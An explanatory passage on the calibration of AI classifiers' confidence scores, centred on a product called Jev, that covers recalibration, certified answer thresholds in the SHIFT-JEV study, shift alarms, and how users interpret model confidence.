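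Islam also found that recalibration needed few labels. Temperature scaling fitted on 50 labelled messages lowered the median ECE on the remaining messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and 400 labels lowered it only to 0.058. In 6.2% of messages, however, Jev gave the correct intent a probability of exactly zero, which temperature scaling cannot raise. These zeros may be small probabilities rounded down, since *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) found that Jev returns only two decimals.

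The direction of the error also changes with the task. Rafe and Das found, as Islam reports, that Jev's probabilities were not extreme enough when it was applied to police reports of road crashes in Texas. Recalibration lowered the ECE from 0.023 to 0.007. When Deußer and colleagues asked Jev about many possible labels for the same text, its average probability of "yes" was 20.9%, although only 4.1% of the labels applied. A correction that works for one of these tasks would make calibration worse on another.

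Molas (2026) argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* that this problem has no general solution. Companies receive different mixes of inputs, but Jev gives every company the same probability for the same input, so each would have to recalibrate on its own labels.

Jev also has no built-in way to abstain. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, compared Jev's probabilities with known true probabilities and found a pattern consistent with Jev having a hidden third answer, "unknown", besides true and false. Correcting for this pattern raised the median of an accuracy measure from 0.771 to 0.978. The evidence is indirect, Jev's workings are not public, and other explanations may fit the pattern.

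A developer can add an abstain option to the list. Deußer and colleagues did this for a dataset of 150 request types, adding an option for requests that fit none of them. Jev chose that option for 77.6% of the requests that belonged there and assigned the rest of these to a type that did not fit.

Calibration also varies among competing products. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a study of such models inside AI agents, measured an ECE of 0.026 for Cygnet, 0.068 for Jev and 0.266 for Vega-27B. OpenAI Decisions returns a separate confidence value, which had an ECE of 0.139. This confidence value was too low, so a program with a fixed threshold would have withheld many correct answers.

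### Certified thresholds in SHIFT-JEV

A customer could replace a hand-picked threshold with a certified one. In October 2026, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues tested this in *SHIFT-JEV*, using two open Qwen3 models (0.6 and 4 billion parameters) instead of Jev. They gave the models numbered options and read the probability of each number. This imitates Jev's type of output, but the results may not carry over to Jev's own scores.

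They used half of the labelled sample to train a risk score and propose thresholds, and tested these in a fixed order on the other half, using the exact binomial bound with δ = 0.1. They then applied the chosen threshold to nine sets of questions that differed from the labelled sample, such as new subjects, a different mix of correct answers or reworded options. Three training runs gave 27 tests per model. The table shows the results for a 10% limit on selective error:

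| Model and method | Answer rate | Selective error | Tests over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, top probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| 0.6B, learned risk score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| 0.6B, conformal sets | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 of 27 |
| 4B, top probability | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| 4B, learned risk score | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
| 4B, conformal sets | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 of 27 |

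The conformal method answers only when its prediction set contains a single option, and it is not designed to limit selective error. The other two methods' certificates were valid only for questions like those in the labelled sample. There were also large failures that are not visible in the averages. On two of the nine question sets, 30% to 60% of the smaller model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong.

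The learned score combines the top probability with other signals, including its lead over the second-highest probability and the number of options. It ranked answers within each set about as well as the top probability alone. Saeed and colleagues suggest that it did better because a single threshold on the top probability does not suit tasks with very different numbers of options. Jev's customers may have the same problem if they use one threshold throughout a program.

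With a 5% error limit, the full SHIFT-JEV method abstained on every familiar question in five of six runs. The labelled half had only 400 answers, too few to certify that limit unless the accepted answers were almost free of errors. In one run, the search stopped when the strictest threshold failed, although looser ones would have passed.

The researchers also removed the correct option from some questions, leaving no correct answer. The full method abstained on only about 40% of these questions. A company that forgets to list an option could face the same problem, and a certificate based on complete lists would not cover it.

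When the researchers changed how often each option was correct, alarms based on confidence detected the change in at most 1% of simulated streams of questions. An alarm based on how often the model chose each option detected it in 95% of streams for the smaller model and 99% for the larger. An operator can run this check without marking any answers, but still has to mark some to find the new error rate, because an alarm only shows that something has changed.

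### How people read a model's confidence

Jev's scores go to software, but most chatbot users see only text and have to judge from it whether the answer is right. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's judgements with the models' internal confidence. Participants read a multiple-choice or short-answer question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

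Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the models' accuracy, and they were worse than the models' internal confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when the wording of the explanations matched the models' internal confidence, for instance by expressing doubt when it was low. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

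The way a system words its doubt also affects users. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao et al., 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, participants agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

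Showing users a model's confidence does not guarantee better decisions either, since a person who distrusts an answer still needs another way to find the right one. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), participants predicted whether a person's income was above $50,000, with advice from a model. Those who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their final predictions were not more accurate.

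Users' trust in a system also depends on its past errors. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues had people bet on whether an AI system's answers were right. A few confidently wrong answers reduced their trust and their winnings, and trust recovered slowly. After such errors, a user may ignore the system's confidence score even if it has since been corrected.

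The cost of misreading a score can be large even if the score is exactly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a score of 0.95 and another 100 a score of 0.80. A correct answer that the user acts on earns one point and a wrong one loses nine:

| How the user reads the scores | Right answers used | Wrong answers used | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts only above 90% | 95 | 5 | 50 |
| Treats both scores as "reliable" | 175 | 25 | −50 |
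| Ignores all the answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second user loses points by treating 80% as high enough when the penalty calls for at least 90%. According to ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, calibrated scores let users estimate the average loss from a decision but do not make a model useful for individual decisions. Users must also make that estimate to benefit from it.

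Users who rely on something other than the confidence score can lose the benefit of calibration. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a score of 0.95, and five of them are wrong. If 50 of the answers have long explanations and four of the errors are among those 50, a user who trusts only long explanations has an error rate of 8% instead of the 5% implied by the score.

An operator can avoid some of these misreadings by applying the threshold before users see the answer. But the operator then has to set the same penalty for wrong answers for every user, even though a wrong answer is far more harmful when a nurse is checking a dose than when someone is doing a quiz.
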